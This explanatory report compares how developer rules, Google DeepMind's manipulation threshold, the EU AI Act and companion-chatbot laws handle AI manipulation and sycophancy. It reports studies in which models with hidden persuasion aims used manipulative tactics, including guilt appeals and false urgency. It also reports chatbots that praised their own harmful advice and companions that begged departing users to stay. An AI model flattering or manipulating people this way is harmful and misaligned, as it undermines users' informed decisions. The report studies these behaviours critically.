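Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company relies mainly on explaining its reasons and training Claude to use judgment, because fixed rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the highest stakes. According to an article on the legal website Lawfare, the constitution contains seven of these, and at least fourteen other values that Claude has to weigh against each other. The seven prohibitions include one on helping to create weapons of mass destruction but not one on manipulating users.

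The constitution nevertheless treats manipulation as a serious wrong. Claude may change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. El-Sayed and colleagues draw a similar line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

Anthropic adds a practical test. Claude should suspect that it is manipulating people if it would be uncomfortable telling them how it is influencing them, or if it expects that they would be upset to find out. The test will detect hidden influence more easily than open pressure, such as the father's guilt trip in Klenk's example.

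Under the constitution's clause on independent thinking, Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic's reason is partly that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them all toward its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This clause applies to the slight lean, which none of the definitions of manipulation covered.

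Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they can't direct it to manipulate users against the users' interests, for example through false urgency or threats.

### The two documents compared

| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of | Almost never lie or actively deceive, even with a white lie |
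| Means of influence | OpenAI promises not to allow targeted or large-scale manipulation | Use only legitimate means, and exploit no weakness or bias |
| The user's decisions | Point out overlooked consequences, then let the user decide | Respect the user's right to decide matters within their own life |
| Learning and reliance | Explain the trade-off and offer a choice | Avoid reliance that the user would not endorse on reflection |
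| Relationships | Encourage contact with others and don't replace it | Give support, but care whether the user has other support |
| Conflicts between rules | Five levels of authority | Mostly judgment, with a few absolute prohibitions |

Under the constitution, the assistant in the earlier example may not say that the user's dog did not suffer if the vet's notes suggest it did. Anthropic discusses a similar case, in which the owner of a pet that died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude can answer that hindsight gives a clarity the owner did not have at the time, and that their grief shows how much they cared, without claiming that nothing could have been done. Claude may therefore choose, out of kindness, which truths to emphasize. This freedom could be used to disguise one-sided selection, so the constitution also forbids creating a false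 impression through true statements.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Outsiders can check compliance with a rule more easily than the quality of a model's judgment, and Anthropic accepts that rules can be more predictable and testable. Relying on the model's judgment also has a particular weakness in cases of manipulation. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated feedback nearly always described their harmful advice as good for the user. If training has distorted a model's judgment in this way, asking it to examine its own influence may not help.

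### Checking whether models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its products don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to 日本時事新聞. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe presented OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow the Model Spec.

Tests of this kind work best when a single reply shows the breach. For example, a tester can submit a bad business plan and see whether the assistant praises it. A one-sided selection of facts is harder to detect, because the tester has to know which objections the assistant left out. Tests can also miss an assistant that treats a small group of users differently, as the simulated therapy chatbots did.

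Detecting a hidden bias requires many more tests. Suppose an assistant should recommend staying in a job in half of a set of evenly balanced cases, but does so in 52 percent. An auditor would need about 4,900 answers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would also have to show that the cases were balanced, because otherwise the assistant might be right to recommend staying more often.

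### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Unlike behavior rules, which apply to every reply, risk thresholds apply to what a model can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

A model reaches the threshold in Google's framework if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and may change it considerably. It gives no numerical cutoff for a substantial change. AI systems have moved opinions by about 13 points in experiments, but this doesn't establish whether they meet the threshold, because the expected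 harm must also be severe.

Google runs early warning tests to see how close a model is to the manipulation threshold. If a model reached it, Google would have to write a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body would have to accept the safety case before public release. Google recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, partly because manipulation does harm more slowly than something like a biological weapon, and society has some ability to defend itself.

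The framework treats manipulation as misuse, in which somebody uses the model to cause harm. It therefore doesn't address an ordinary assistant that learns to flatter people because of how Google trained it. When judging a release, Google may also consider whether other companies' public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards. The added risk may be small in that case, but if every company reasoned this way, each could justify a release by pointing to the others.

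### Google DeepMind's tests with people

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe the tests behind this threshold in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health in each country.

Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favored one side, while the others talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges. Both versions of the model had a hidden aim of moving the participant toward a particular option. One was told to use specific manipulative tactics. The other was not, and was instructed not to deceive people or invent information.

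Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The petitions, investment funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues report results as odds ratios. If 20 percent of the people who read cards changed sides, their odds of doing so would be 1 to 4. If a third of those who talked with the model changed sides, their odds would be 1 to 2. The odds ratio between the two groups would then be 2.

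| Subject | Participants' choice | Main results compared with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a policy | Both versions changed beliefs more often and led more people to agree to sign a petition |
| Finance | How to divide $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one | Both versions changed beliefs more often and led more people to invest their bonus |
| Health | Which of two supplements to prefer | The version with tactics reversed more people's preferences, while the other strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did |

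In the policy conversations, a second AI model checked replies for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies from the model that had been told to use them. The other model, which had been given only a hidden aim and told not to deceive, still used at least one in 8.8 percent of its replies.

Using more tactics did not reliably change more minds. The two versions did not differ significantly in the policy studies, or on most measures in the finance studies. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, and attacks on other groups with more. These are correlations, and the model may have used certain tactics mainly on people who were already resisting.

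The results give regulators a reason to consider tactics as well as effects, since a rule based only on effects would not cover a manipulative attempt that failed. But they don't show how much of the effect came from manipulation. The measures count every change of belief, including those caused by good arguments, and no group had a balanced conversation with the model. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in the finance studies, people may have learned more from talking than from reading cards.

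Results in India also differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from one country may be a poor guide to results in another. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship, voice conversations or detailed personalization. They also could not ethically cause the serious harm that Google's threshold concerns.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

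In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion as a risk category from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses for severe risks. Persuasion had been one of the framework's four original categories, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as borderline "medium" in it.

Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Severe harm means the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

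This is a reasonable way to set priorities if persuasion rarely causes sudden disasters. The effects of single conversations mostly fade, and foreign influence campaigns have struggled to find an audience. But the criteria leave out harm that builds up gradually across many users, such as the harm from a model that leans toward a mistaken view. The change also removed a reason to measure persuasiveness before each release.

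Ten days later, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew because it was sycophantic. The old category would probably not have prevented the release, because it covered a model's ability to write persuasive content, and an assistant can flatter people without being especially persuasive.

The two companies' policies differ less in Europe than their frameworks suggest, because both have signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess.

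### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5, a system is illegal if all of the following are true:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
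3. This causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that distort behavior by exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only if the system causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. What El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm is not enough for a ban to apply.

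If the praise leads the user with the flawed business plan to invest and lose their savings, the third and fourth conditions may be met. If a friend talks them out of investing, a regulator would have to argue that serious loss was still likely. In either case, the regulator would also have to show that the flattery was "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, although the developers may only have wanted high ratings.

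Critics object that the EU AI Act does not define "manipulative", "deceptive" or "subliminal". Philosophers disagree about what "manipulative" means, so two courts could rule differently on the same plea from a companion chatbot. Intent is also hard to establish when the behavior came from training and nobody instructed the system to manipulate.

The EU AI Act partly answers the objection about intention. Article 5 covers techniques with the "effect" of distorting behavior, and the Act's preamble says that a company need not have intended the significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 add that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback, and that the ban can apply even if no person intended this. However, courts must still give some meaning to the word "purposefully" in Article 5, and the guidelines do not bind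 them.

Proving that an assistant caused a decision may be harder. Suppose an assistant changes the decisions of 1,000 of its 100,000 users. A large experiment could show that the effect exists, but it couldn't identify the 1,000 people, so any one of them would struggle to prove that they would otherwise have decided differently.

### Companion chatbot laws

Newer laws specifically address companion chatbots. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires these services to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis help. The services must also tell users at the start that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours in a long conversation.

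A California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Users known to be minors must get a reminder every three hours to take a break, and operators must take steps to keep sexual content from them. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

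These duties are much easier to check than a ban on manipulation, because an inspector can see whether a reminder appears. But a companion can disclose that it is artificial and still beg a user who says goodbye to stay, and a conversation that lasts 20 minutes longer as a result may still end before the three-hour reminder. An early version of the California bill would have required reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement.

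China's internet regulator proposed a more direct rule in a draft of December 2025. Emotional companions would have to provide an easy way to leave, stop when the user asked, and not obstruct a user who wanted to go. An inspector could test this the way researchers tested six companion apps, by having simulated users say goodbye.

Developers are also changing their own rules for younger users. In August 2026, OpenAI announced clearer principles for how its models should relate to teenagers (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

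### How the rules decide the four cases

The verdicts below are inferences from the rules, and a court or developer might reach others.

| Rule | Flattery | One-sided facts | Slight lean | Plea at goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | Breach | Breach if the user wants a balanced answer | Probably allowed | Probably a breach |
| Claude's constitution | Breach | Breach if the user wants a balanced answer | Discouraged if it promotes Claude's own view | Breach |
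| Google's threshold | Not covered | Relevant only if severe harm is likely | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU ban | Possible if the user loses a lot of money | Unlikely, because harm is hard to show | No | Possible if serious harm builds up, for example to a child |
| New York and California laws | No | No | No | No, as long as required notices appear |

Developers' voluntary rules are stricter than the law in all four cases. But a developer can change its rules at any time, and a user harmed when it breaks them may have no legal remedy.

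### Design measures

Developers could also design assistants to have less undue influence. Researchers have tested only some of the proposed measures.

| Measure | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use only accurate claims | Tested on conspiracy theories | True facts can still mislead |
| Present the best case for both sides | Proposed after the analysts' trial | Someone decides which sides deserve a case |
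| Ask for the user's view first | Proposed, with discouraging indirect evidence | People may abandon the view they gave |
| Keep replies short and slow | Reduced persuasion in an experiment, but not tested as a safeguard | Users also get less information |
| Disclose that the speaker is an AI | Required by some laws | People who know this can still be persuaded |

Instructing models to be accurate weakened their arguments for conspiracy theories, but it would do little to prevent one-sided persuasion that uses only true facts, such as a list of thirty facts in favor of a rail line.

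Presenting both cases would deal with those facts directly and might also have reduced the agent's influence on the analysts. Velez and colleagues gave an assistant balanced instructions as a comparison in one test, but they did not measure how well balance protects people from an assistant's own preferences. An assistant that presents both sides can still favor one by choosing a weak version of the other.

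Asking for the user's view first seems less promising by itself, because analysts often switched after stating a preference. But the researchers did not randomly choose which analysts stated one, so asking everyone might work better or worse than these results suggest. A new trial could randomly assign analysts to an agent that argues for one method, one that argues for both, or one that asks first, and compare how often their choices follow the agent's preference.

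### The cost of strict limits

Strict limits on influence could also block useful advice. A rule against any large change in belief would stop an assistant from talking someone out of a conspiracy theory or warning them about a dangerous drug interaction. A rule requiring it to make the best case for every view would force it to argue that aircraft spread chemicals to control people's behavior. Even a weaker rule might make assistants vague when users need a clear answer.

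Akbulut and colleagues' health studies may offer an example. Participants found the model less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects. The researchers suggest that the model's built-in health safeguards may have made conversations less engaging, though they did not test this.

Most of the limits described here restrict how an assistant influences people rather than how much. Anthropic allows Claude to persuade with evidence, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act exempts lawful medical treatment and ordinary advertising that complies with the law from its ban on manipulation. An assistant can therefore tell a smoker plainly to quit and explain why.

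Limits on method still leave hard cases, because companies that fear penalties may withdraw a service instead of working out what is allowed. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a separate bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom supported the aim but thought such broad restrictions could unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using these products. Some minors use chatbots for schoolwork, and others may have nobody else to talk to.
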